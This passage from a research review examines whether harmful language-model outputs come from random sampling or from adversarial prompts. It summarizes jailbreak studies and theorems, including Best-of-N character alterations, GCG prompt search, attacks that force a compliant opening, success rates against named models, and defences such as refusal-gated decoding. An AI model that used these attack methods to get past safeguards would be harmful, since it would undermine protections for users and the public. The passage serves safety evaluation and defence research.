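Jiang and Haghtalab distinguish this from the fact that softmax gives every token a positive probability. A token with positive probability might still never rank first, so it's possible that no prompt makes greedy decoding produce a given text. Surjectivity can make the token rank first. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's vector. Since the network can reach any hidden state, some input produces one equal to the target token's vector multiplied by a large number λ. If that vector is sufficiently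 distinct from the others, the target token then has the highest logit, by a margin that grows with λ. Multiplying the logits by λ has the same effect as dividing the temperature by λ, so the right input makes the model behave almost greedily even when the operator is sampling.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can choose the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network receives. A user can choose only tokens, and a fixed table turns each token into its own embedding. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this permits only 50,000 points at each position, while the theorem allows any point in the space. The input that the theorem guarantees will almost never be one that a user can type, and Jiang and Haghtalab say that their results don't directly apply to attacks through prompts.

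The full claim fails for typed prompts of limited length. A greedy decoder gives one answer per prompt, so it can't give more answers than there are prompts. There are vastly more texts of 200 tokens than prompts of up to 100 tokens, so these prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of those texts. A developer still can't conclude that the model is safe, because one reachable harmful text is enough to make it unsafe, and counting doesn't identify which texts are unreachable.

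Someone who runs a model on their own computer can supply embeddings directly. Jiang and Haghtalab did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found an input that made its last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a *New York Times* article published in 2025, years after the model was trained. The restriction also matters less outside text. Jiang and Haghtalab prove a similar result for a type of robot controller that receives a stream of observations, such as video, and conclude that suitable observations could make it perform almost any sequence of movements.

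Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't provide a way to find the input, and an attacker who wants a particular output has to know that output beforehand. This limits the danger with text, since someone who can already write out a dangerous recipe doesn't need the model. But Jiang and Haghtalab point out that an attacker can aim for only the opening of an answer. If a prompt forces the model to begin by agreeing, the rest of the answer tends to follow from that opening and may contain things the attacker didn't know. This is close to the case of the single decisive token in the three-prompt table.

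### Experiments at temperature zero in 2024

In two studies from 2024, researchers sent typed requests to safety-trained models at temperature zero. Developers have since replaced those models, so the success rates are out of date. The study designs are still useful because they separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of random sampling.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They sent each request to a model repeatedly, with small random changes to the request's characters each time, until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked. With up to 10,000 attempts per request at temperature 1, the rate was 89% on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and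 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single attempt with the unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Those figures alone don't show that the alterations mattered, because each of the 10,000 attempts at temperature 1 was also a new random draw. Hughes and colleagues therefore sent each unaltered request 500 times. At temperature 1, this worked for about 7% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 24% when they altered the requests. Across Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alterations multiplied the success rate by between 3.5 and 22. At temperature zero, sending an unaltered request 500 times worked hardly more often than sending it once, as expected if the same input always gives the same output.

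When the full attack, alterations included, was repeated at temperature zero, its success rate on text requests fell by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other models in between. Sampling noise therefore contributed a good deal on some models and almost nothing on others, but the attack still worked on all of them without it. It still worked because the alterations are also a source of randomness. Each altered request is a new prompt with its own greedy answer, so an attacker who tries thousands of them is sampling from the set of prompts, and the operator's temperature setting has no effect on that sampling.

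A finding from the same paper counts against a clean separation between sampling randomness and adversarial inputs. When Hughes and colleagues resent altered requests that had worked once, the requests worked again only about 20% of the time. At temperature 1 the rates were 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Many of the successes must therefore have depended on a lucky sample as well as a suitable prompt. At temperature zero, most of the prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never, much as we would expect from the rounding in the three-prompt table. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the average rose only from 46% at temperature 1 to 52% at temperature zero, even though the results for individual prompts moved towards the extremes.

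Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds by exploiting the system's randomness, not by finding prompts that reliably cause harm. That is a fair reading of the results at temperature 1, but it fits the attack at temperature 0 less well. The only randomness left there was numerical nondeterminism, which they judged to have contributed little compared with the alterations.

The other study used greedy decoding from the start. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on 450 harmful requests in 45 categories. They made 25 copies of each request with random edits, which either affected about 5% of the characters or inserted a random string of similar length. An unedited request always gets the same answer under greedy decoding, so any extra successes must come from the edits. An automatic judge is more likely to make a mistake somewhere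 in 25 answers than in one, so they counted a success only when the judge flagged enough of the answers. They set the thresholds with the help of 1,220 outputs that people had checked.

Random edits to harmful requests raised the success rate by about 11 to 21 percentage points on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, all of which had safety training. Nobody had designed the edits to exploit a weakness, and the program that made them got no feedback from the model. If two dozen random variations on a request are enough to find a harmful greedy answer for an extra tenth to a fifth of requests, prompts that produce harmful answers can't have been rare among variations on the requests these models refused.

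Vega and colleagues also ran the models with sampling, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. Raising the temperature increased the success rate even without edits. Adding edits to sampling tended to lower the rate overall, although deleting characters still raised it on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. The 25 random draws had probably already succeeded on many of the requests where edits would have succeeded, which suggests that the two sources of failure overlap more than the fixed-function argument alone implies.

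The largest changes in the study came from retraining. A safety method called circuit breaking, applied to the model Mistral 7B, cut the success rate by an average of 55.9 percentage points under greedy decoding. The fixed-function argument predicts this, because retraining replaces g with a different function, though the new function isn't guaranteed to avoid F. Vega and colleagues also tested a version of the model Zephyr 7B that its developers had trained to resist nonsense text of one length at the end of a request. The protection extended to longer nonsense but was weaker against shorter nonsense, and the model refused more harmless requests when they ended in nonsense.

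### Attacks on the models of 2026

Results for current models vary widely between developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. In reports from November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 6.2%.

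A 5.7% success rate could mean that about one attack in 18 works every time and the rest never do, or that every attack works 5.7% of the time. Greedy decoding would change nothing in the first case, but in the second it would stop every attack if a single refuse-or-comply token decided each answer. Testers could tell the two cases apart by sending each attack many times, as Hughes and colleagues did.

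The research institute FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to break a model's safeguards reliably, which leaves less room for luck. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the institute tested four leading models under identical conditions, trying to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

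When a search finds no prompt that makes a model produce a harmful answer, that doesn't establish that g(x) is never in F. The same limit applies to the most favorable statements from developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Anthropic attaches classifiers to the model that block risky exchanges about subjects such as cybersecurity, and it has set them cautiously enough that they also block some harmless requests. In the fixed-function argument, the classifiers are part of g. They can keep a harmful answer from the user even when the underlying network would produce one, and the surjectivity theorem doesn't rule this out. Jiang and Haghtalab take their result as evidence that safety training alone isn't a sufficient defense.

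Whether a prompt injection succeeds can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In June, Anthropic said that its newer Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the lowest attack rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

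## The case that random failures and attacks exploit the same small probabilities

Some attacks need both a well-chosen prompt and a lucky sample, which is why the altered requests that had worked once for Hughes and colleagues usually failed when sent again. The third view explains such results by attributing both random failures and attacks to the small probability of harmful text that remains after safety training.

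### A model as a mixture of two sources

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behavior, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. Their central assumption is that the model's distribution over texts is a mixture:

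P(text) = α · P_bad(text) + (1 − α) · P_good(text)

The model is treated as if one of two sources, one good and one bad, were chosen at random at the start and then wrote the whole text. α is the probability of choosing the bad source before the model has read any prompt. The idea comes from the training data, which contains text from both polite and abusive places. P_bad stands for all the badly behaved places combined.

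A prompt is the opening of a text, so it is evidence about which source is writing. Bayes' rule gives

odds of the bad source after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)

Suppose the bad source's share, α, is one in a million. If the bad source is a thousand times more likely than the good one to write a certain sentence, a prompt consisting of that sentence raises the odds of the bad source to about one in a thousand. A second such sentence makes the odds roughly even, without changing either source.

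The distinguishability, β, measures how fast this evidence builds up. When the bad source writes the sentences, each one adds more than β, on average, to the natural logarithm of P_bad / P_good, so the average total after n sentences is more than β · n. At least one text must match or exceed this average, so there is a prompt of n sentences that the bad source is more than e^(βn) times as likely to write as the good one.

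A negative number γ describes how bad the bad source is. The source's average score must be at most γ for every prompt it continues.

### The guaranteed length of a harmful prompt

Under these assumptions, for any small tolerance ε there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The model then behaves almost as badly as its bad source.

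The proof starts with a prompt of that length, which can make the bad source at least 4 / (α · ε) times more likely than the good one. By Bayes' rule, the good source then has a weight of at most ε/4. Scores run from −1 to +1, so the good source can raise the average by at most twice its weight, or ε/2, which is within the tolerance.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that, for Meta's Llama models, log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. That puts α between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. With ε = 0.1, the last two terms add up to about 3.7. The guaranteed length is then (18 + 3.7) / 20, or about 1.1 sentences, with the values most favorable to an attacker, and (30 + 3.7) / 5, or about 6.7 sentences, with the least favorable.

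The table shows how the weight of the bad source grows when log 1/α is 18, β is 5 and each sentence adds exactly β.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 66 million |
| 1 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

The model looks almost perfectly safe for the first two sentences, but by the fourth its output comes mostly from the bad source. The change happens after about log(1/α) / β sentences, which is 3.6 here.

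The prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad source rarer protects a model far better against random failures than against an attacker. If the source becomes ten times less likely, random failures also fall by a factor of ten, but the prompt guaranteed to work grows by only 2.3/β sentences, or about a tenth to a half of a sentence.

Wolf and colleagues also considered a defense in which the operator generates n answers and shows the user only the best one. This is the reverse of the Best-of-N attack, in which the attacker keeps trying until one answer is harmful. If the operator always identifies the best answer, the user gets a bad one only when all n come from the bad source. At a weight of 95%, the chance that 100 answers are all bad is 0.6%. But with β at 5, one more sentence raises the weight to 99.96% and the chance to about 97%. The defense adds log(n) / β sentences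 to the guaranteed length. For 100 answers, that is between a quarter of a sentence and just under one, depending on β.

An operator can place fixed instructions on how to behave before every conversation. These count as evidence for the good source, and by the authors' estimates the attacker must add roughly two to three sentences for each sentence of instructions, plus a smaller correction. The model's own polite replies have a similar effect. Both defenses lengthen the guaranteed prompt, but neither rules it out. If the system accepted only short prompts, the guarantee might not apply.

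In a remark after the theorem on best-of-n, Wolf and colleagues add that greedy decoding doesn't help against a harmful prompt, because the prompt makes the entire distribution converge to the bad source. Greedy decoding avoids rare bad draws on an ordinary prompt, where the bad source has too little weight to affect which token ranks first, but after a harmful prompt the most likely tokens are those of the bad source. The remark is plausible but not proved. The assumption about γ concerns the average of the bad source's outputs, and a greedy answer can be harmless even when most sampled answers aren't, as the earlier example with cautious and eager openings showed.

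### Why a positive probability is not enough

Softmax gives every text a positive probability, but that doesn't mean the theorem covers every harmful text. The abstract extends the result to any behavior with a finite probability, though only "within the limits of this framework".

A model could make each sentence harmful with probability 0.1%, whatever came before. Harmful text would always have a positive probability, but attacks on this model would be impossible because no prompt could raise that probability. The theorem doesn't apply because the model has no bad source of the required kind. If a source that wrote only harmful sentences had weight α in the model, the model would write n harmful sentences in a row with probability at least α, for every n. The actual probability is 0.001^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so α must be zero.

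The proof therefore needs a part of the distribution that keeps behaving badly and whose text differs noticeably from the rest. Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the theorem's substantive claims are that β is above zero and that the bad part stays bad.

The formal condition is very demanding because it requires the bad source to behave badly after every possible prompt, including those on unrelated topics such as gardening. But the proof uses this condition only for the one prompt it constructs, so it is enough for the source to stay bad after its own bad text. The condition on β can also be weaker. Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence per sentence may shrink as the prompt grows, provided it shrinks slowly enough that the total still grows without limit. If the total levels off before it reaches log 1/α, the bad source may never dominate.

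*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that training which only reweights a model's outputs can make harmful text rarer but can't eliminate it. That is correct, but it shows only that p(x) is above zero, which is also true of the imaginary model above, even though that model has no harmful prompts to find. In the paper's experiments, filters reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero. The experiments used a keyword list to identify harmful outputs, so some of the remaining ones may have been misclassified.

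*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) gives part of the argument stronger support. Developers commonly train a model to earn high ratings while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version. The best solution multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by some positive factor, so an answer that was possible before stays possible. The paper also derives a lower bound on an attacker's chance of finding a working prompt. The bound applies to whole passages, whereas Wolf and colleagues score single sentences, and it doesn't need a bad source. But it assumes a large part of what a skeptic would want proved, namely that the attacker can move the model's distribution some distance towards harm by rewording the request.

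### Experiments on Llama 2, and an independent test

Nobody knows how to extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. The good source was Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model that newer ones have since replaced. For the bad source, they fine-tuned a copy of the same model (trained it a little further) on statements that displayed the unwanted behavior. β was about 20 when that behavior was disagreeableness and roughly half that when it was hostility to immigration.

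In another test, they gave the chat model longer and longer passages written by a badly behaved copy of it, and measured how much the two models' predictions still differed. The difference shrank roughly linearly over the first three sentences, and the slope implied that the model would start behaving like the copy after about three. People then judged the model's answers, 32 for each length of each of ten passages. After one sentence, every answer was acceptable. The acceptable share fell at about the predicted length, and the usual safety instructions delayed the fall by about one sentence.

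This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A fine-tuned copy is a different model, not a part of the original's distribution. The chat model was also tested with two different prompt formats. To stand in for the good source, it had to keep behaving well, so the researchers presented the copy's text in a format it could resist. They used another format to make it misbehave. The β of 20 therefore comes from text that did not make the model misbehave. If the chat model really contained a source like the copy, with an α in the estimated range, a prompt with that β should have made it misbehave within a sentence or two. The readers also judged only the first sentence of each answer. The experiments support the general pattern of a slow start and a rapid change, but not the particular lengths.

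A separate group, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), tested the claim that safety training mostly lowers α. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* gives a formula for how a model's behavior changes as the prompt fills with examples. The formula is also a mixture in which the examples reweight the parts. It has separate terms for a behavior's starting weight and for how well the model has learned the behavior, so fitting it before and after safety training shows which of them changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, safety training lowered the starting weight of harmful behavior but not how readily the model picked it up from examples.

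They also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five random generators, then trained them further on text from just one. A little of this extra training sharply changed how much weight the models initially gave each generator, but left their knowledge of the other four intact. With enough extra training, that knowledge faded too, though larger models needed more. The result supports the mixture as a description of light safety training, and suggests that heavier training can damage the bad source itself.

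### Prompt search combined with repeated sampling

If random failures and attacks exploit the same small probabilities, an attack that fails on one sampled answer may still be close to succeeding, and sampling more answers should reveal this. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues tested this on four open models in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B had ordinary safety training. The other two had extra protection: a Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, and a Llama 2 7B that its developers had trained to refuse even after starting to comply.

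The researchers used the first 100 requests in HarmBench and five existing programs that search for prompts. They compared the usual measure of success, a single greedy answer to the final prompt, with the chance of at least one harmful answer among 50 sampled at temperature 0.7. They also sent the requests without any attack, up to 1,000 times each. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer. The two columns with prompt search show results from whichever program did best on each model.

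| Model | No attack, one greedy answer | No attack, 1,000 sampled answers | Prompt search, one greedy answer | Prompt search, 50 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 45–51% | 61% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 61–71% | 71% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 1% | 9–13% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 0% | 9% | 12% | 54% |

The ranges come from two temperatures, 0.7 and 1, and the attacker never did worse at the higher one. For Llama 3.1 8B without an attack, the main text of the paper gives 46% success with 50 answers and 65% with 1,000. Raising the temperature stopped helping the attacker at about 1. Above that, success fell steeply because the answers became incoherent.

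Going from one greedy answer to 50 sampled ones changes both the number of answers and the way the model decodes them. The attacker benefits from the number of answers, not the decoding method, because each new sample is another chance to get a different answer. Across the experiments, a single greedy answer was harmful 16.4% of the time and a single sampled answer 14.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

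Sampling more answers can also change which model looks safer. GCG, one of the five search programs, succeeded on 25% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 32% against Llama 3.1 8B when each model gave a single greedy answer. With 50 sampled answers, the rates were 73% for Gemma and 65% for Llama. For at least 48 of the 100 requests, Gemma's greedy answer was harmless but at least one of its 50 sampled answers was harmful. A developer who tested only with greedy decoding would have wrongly chosen Gemma for a service that lets people ask again.

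The automatic judge in these experiments was often wrong. People who checked 400 answers that it had flagged agreed on only 59% of the greedy ones and 54% of those that were the only flagged answer in their set. After Beyer and colleagues corrected for these errors, the GCG figures were 20% and 25% for one answer and 70% and 62% for 50, so the ranking still changed. The models are small and no longer new, though two of the search programs also gained from repeated sampling on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

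### Fewer refusals, but no worse answers

The most direct evidence for a shared source is that a successful search mainly reduced the number of refusals and hardly changed the share of the other answers that were harmful. Beyer and colleagues found this by tracking three clusters in the judge's scores as the search went on: refusals, answers that complied but were incomplete or beside the point, and harmful answers.

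A prompt's failure probability can be written as

p(x) = (chance of not refusing) × (chance of harm, given no refusal)

and prompt search mostly raised the first factor. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the time and 40% of its other answers are harmful, so that p(x) is 0.4%. If a better prompt cuts refusals to 50%, p(x) rises to 20%, although the answers behind the refusals are no more harmful than they were. Someone who resends the original request gets past the refusal by luck, and an attacker gets past it by choosing the prompt.

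This is close to what the mixture predicts, with compliance as the bad source. One of the five programs looked for harmful answers, not merely compliant ones, and it showed almost the same pattern, which Beyer and colleagues couldn't explain. The exception was the Llama 2 model trained to recover, whose compliant answers became harmful more often during GCG attacks, as one might expect if part of its protection comes after the opening.

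Harmful answers can differ even when their share stays constant. Their wording depended on how the program had searched for the prompt, and some of it was unlike the model's usual style. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, one other program kept finding better prompts. Much of the other programs' apparent success came from good starting prompts or from sampling many answers along the way, which gave them more chances to draw a harmful one.

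*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traces the weakness of refusals to safety training, which it says mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If the model begins with a refusal, it continues to refuse. If it begins some other way, safety training has barely changed how it continues. An unlucky draw can produce such an opening, and so can a prompt that an attacker has optimised to make the model start by complying. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defense, still treats this weakness as an established fact about current models.

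### Whether one source means one remedy

People who treat random failures and attacks as separate problems can accept all of this and still object that a shared source doesn't make the remedies the same. Turning off sampling prevents rare bad draws but does nothing against a prompt that has given the bad source most of the weight. Limiting prompt length makes attacks harder but doesn't change the chance of a bad draw on a short, ordinary question.

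Even a single remedy can have very different effects on the two. In the theorem, chance failures depend on α and the length of a harmful prompt depends on both α and β. Wolf and colleagues estimated β for Llama 2 before safety training as well, and it was about a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer and at the same time easier to tell apart from good behavior, which helps an attacker. To see what this could mean, suppose training raises log 1/α from 6 to 18 and β from 1.5 to 7.5. Random failures become about 160,000 times rarer, but the guaranteed prompt shrinks from 6.5 sentences to 2.9. (These guarantees are upper limits on the shortest harmful prompt. In the actual experiments the untrained model began to misbehave sooner than the trained one, so safety training did not make the attack easier in practice.)

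The two protected models in the table support the objection. Without an attack, they were about equally safe, and even 1,000 draws produced a harmful answer for only 9% to 13% of requests. Under prompt search with 50 draws, the figure stayed at 13% for the model with circuit breaking but reached 54% for the model trained to recover. The models started from different versions of Llama, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two training methods. It does show that models with similar rates of random failure can differ fourfold under attack.

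Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the two in another way. His formula gives the chance that a randomly altered request gets a harmful answer as

p = exp(−A − H / T)

where T is the temperature, A is a barrier that belongs to the request, and H is a second barrier that each alteration draws at random. Resending the same altered request means trying the same H again, whereas a new alteration may find a lower one. Suppose A is 2. If H is 1, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of harm from 5.0% to 1.8%. If the attacker has found an alteration for which H is 0.1, the chance falls only from 12.2% to 11.1%. Lowering the temperature therefore works best against the alterations that were least dangerous to begin with.

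Biroli fitted the formula to five open models using up to 100 alterations per request, and it predicted success rates for up to 10,000. The formula can't hold all the way down to temperature zero, where it predicts that practically every attack would fail, because randomly altered requests still worked at that setting in the tests by Hughes and colleagues.

Some remedies help against both random failures and attacks. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* extended the effect of safety training further into the answer, and the resulting model better resisted both unlucky sampling and optimised prompts. Su and colleagues changed the training objective so that, for harmful requests, the model stays close to the answers an earlier version gave to a safer wording of the request. Averaged over plain requests and ten kinds of attack, the success rate on HarmBench fell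 from 42% to 37%. They measured this with greedy decoding, so a change meant to shift probabilities also changed which tokens ranked first. Both methods retrain the model, so they can change the bad source or its weight on many prompts at once, which no decoding setting can do.

Retraining still doesn't guarantee equal protection. The Llama 2 model in the table that reached 54% under attack came from that same work on deeper safety training. Beyer and colleagues suspect that it learned to recover only from the kinds of harmful opening in its training, and that their prompts led it to other kinds.

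## What turning sampling off changes in practice

Switching to greedy decoding should make a model much safer if sampling noise causes most harmful answers, but should matter little if harmful prompts cause most of them. If random failures and attacks both depend on the same small probabilities of harmful answers, the effect of the switch should depend on how many answers a person can request. Most temperature experiments support the idea that the number of answers matters, although their results seem to conflict at first.

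### Steadier refusals

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four modest-sized open models. The requests came from HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench, and contained no jailbreaks. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the starting state of the pseudo-random generator. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

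A request flips at a given temperature if its five answers don't all get the same label. The table shows the share of requests that flipped.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Greedy decoding cut the flip rate by about a third for Qwen 3 and by nearly four fifths for Llama, compared with temperature 1. Yet the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, came at temperature 1. Larsen cautions that this may not reflect better safety, since answers at that temperature can be too incoherent to be useful.

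Steadiness and safety are different properties. A model that refuses every harmful request has a flip rate of zero, and so does a model that complies with every one. If there were only two labels and the model complied with probability p, the chance that five answers disagree would be

1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5

which is zero when p is 0 or 1, about 41% when p is 10%, and about 94% when p is 50%. The flip rate therefore measures how far the model is from a settled decision, whichever way it leans. Among Larsen's four models, Gemma flipped least but also refused least, at 78.5% of answers. Qwen 3 refused 92.5% of the time and flipped more.

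Many of the flips also concerned mild cases. Decisions were unstable for nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Averaged across the models, 24.9% of requests flipped at least once over all 20 runs. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, that fell to 11.4%, so more than half of the requests that flipped had switched only between refusals and partial answers.

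The remaining flips matter more to an attacker. In 454 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 answers complied. For half of those combinations, Larsen estimated that a person would need two attempts or fewer on average to get a compliant answer. By that estimate, compliance with these requests is not a rare result of sampling. Greedy decoding would fix the model's answer to such a request, but the fixed answer could be a compliant one.

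### Why studies disagree about temperature and harm

The same change in temperature can look good or bad. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests. At temperature 0, it always complies with five and always refuses the rest. At temperature 1, it complies with those five 60% of the time and with ten others 10% of the time.

| Measure | Temperature zero | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of single answers | 5% | 4% |
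| Requests whose five answers disagree | 0% | about 9% |
| Requests with a harmful answer among 50 | 5% | about 15% |

Sampling appears to make the model slightly safer when we count single answers, but it appears to triple the number of dangerous requests when an attacker can ask 50 times.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found much the same pattern in two old chat models from the Llama 2 family. They sent 100 harmful requests under 49 decoding settings and collected 49 answers per request at each setting. About 20% of single answers were harmful, and this barely changed except at the highest temperatures, which went up to 2. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with temperature. A higher temperature made harm less likely for many requests, but for others it raised the chance from almost zero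 to a small one. Over 49 answers, a 1% chance per answer gives a 39% chance of at least one harmful answer, and a 5% chance per answer gives a 92% chance.

The experiment also casts doubt on an earlier comparison of attacks. An attack that only varied the decoding settings scored 89% on Llama 2 13B, while GCG, the program that searches for harmful prompts, scored 31%. But the decoding attack used the best of 392 answers per request, and GCG used only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the gain came from combining varied answers with a large number of attempts, not from the decoding settings alone.

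Different counting methods also explain much of the apparent conflict between Larsen's results and those in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026). Hajra and colleagues found that harm rose steadily with temperature on Qwen 2.5 7B, which Larsen also tested. They counted a request as a failure if any of 64 answers was harmful, whereas Larsen's compliance rate counts each answer separately, so both results can be right.

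Another study counted single answers and still found an effect, but only for some models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained small Llama and Mistral models a little further on harmless data, then tested them with 440 unsafe instructions at temperatures of zero and 0.7. Every Llama-based version was more harmful on average at 0.7. But the results varied so much between training runs that training only one model might have shown the opposite. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based versions.

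The difference may depend on how close each model is to a tie between refusing and complying on borderline requests. When a model makes a single refuse-or-comply decision, greedy decoding always picks the likelier option, as the three-prompt table showed. Switching to sampling therefore raises harm on requests where the probability of compliance is below one half and lowers it where the probability is above one half. A model with many requests just below one half will look worse under sampling, and a model with many just above it will look better. Fraser and colleagues didn't measure these probabilities, so this is a conjecture.

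Incoherent answers may explain some of the rest. Larsen sampled from the whole vocabulary at temperatures up to 1. Fraser and colleagues went no higher than 0.7 and used min-p sampling, set to remove any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. Their sampled answers were therefore less likely to be nonsense, which an automatic judge would probably count as harmless.

Prasad and Pal (2026) ran the widest test of temperature and safety in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collecting about 322,000 answers from nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even when average attack success changed only modestly. They also varied quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. The most compressed versions were at least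 as safe as the originals for seven of the nine models, but on the weakest, SmolLM3-3B, attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. High temperature and compression didn't systematically worsen each other's effects.

Temperature can matter more under attack. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) presents a method for making reasoning models refuse more reliably. In tests on two models trained with it, a collection of jailbreaks succeeded much more often once the temperature passed 0.8. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example of the reverse, in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past a Llama 2 model's safety training. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, but the example is a reason not to assume that a lower temperature is always safer.

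### How many answers a safety test needs

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label of a single answer with the majority label of five answers. The two labels agreed for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per request under greedy decoding and, for most purposes, three to ten at higher temperatures.

That advice suits a test of what a model usually does. It is less suitable for finding rare harm, because a request that produces one dangerous answer in a hundred would still be labelled safe by majority. Three answers would include a dangerous one only about 3% of the time. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, also suggest that about three answers expose most of the harm a tester can observe. But they used small models and simple rules for judging answers. They also drew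 at most five answers per prompt, so they could not have seen the kind of harmful answer that Angell and colleagues found only after 10,000 samples.

Operators can also keep sampling for ordinary requests without letting it replace refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the system first checks whether the greedy answer begins as a refusal. If it does, the system returns that refusal. Otherwise, it starts again and samples at a high temperature.

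In the invented example with 100 requests, this method would block the ten requests that work only occasionally. The other five would still get through, but each would produce a harmful answer only 60% of the time. If each request were made once, 3% of the answers would be harmful on average, a lower share than under either greedy decoding or ordinary sampling. An attacker who made each request 50 times would still get harmful answers to five of them, as under greedy decoding. The method offers no protection once a prompt gets the model to comply under greedy decoding.

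### Consistent mistakes and inconsistent ones

The work of Hägele and colleagues on bias and variance helps to explain what greedy decoding does to mistakes in general. For any question,

error = bias² + variance

Suppose an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a model is right 60% of the time. Its average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Together they make an average squared error of 0.4. (Hägele and colleagues used squared errors of this kind for coding tasks and a measure based on logarithms for multiple-choice questions.)

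If greedy decoding picks the right answer, turning sampling off reduces the error to zero. But suppose the model samples the right answer only 40% of the time and greedy decoding picks a wrong one. Under sampling, the error is 0.6, of which 0.24 is variance. Greedy decoding raises the error to 1, all of it bias. The variance share in Hägele and colleagues' results therefore measures how inconsistent a model's mistakes are, not how many of them an operator could remove by setting the temperature to zero.

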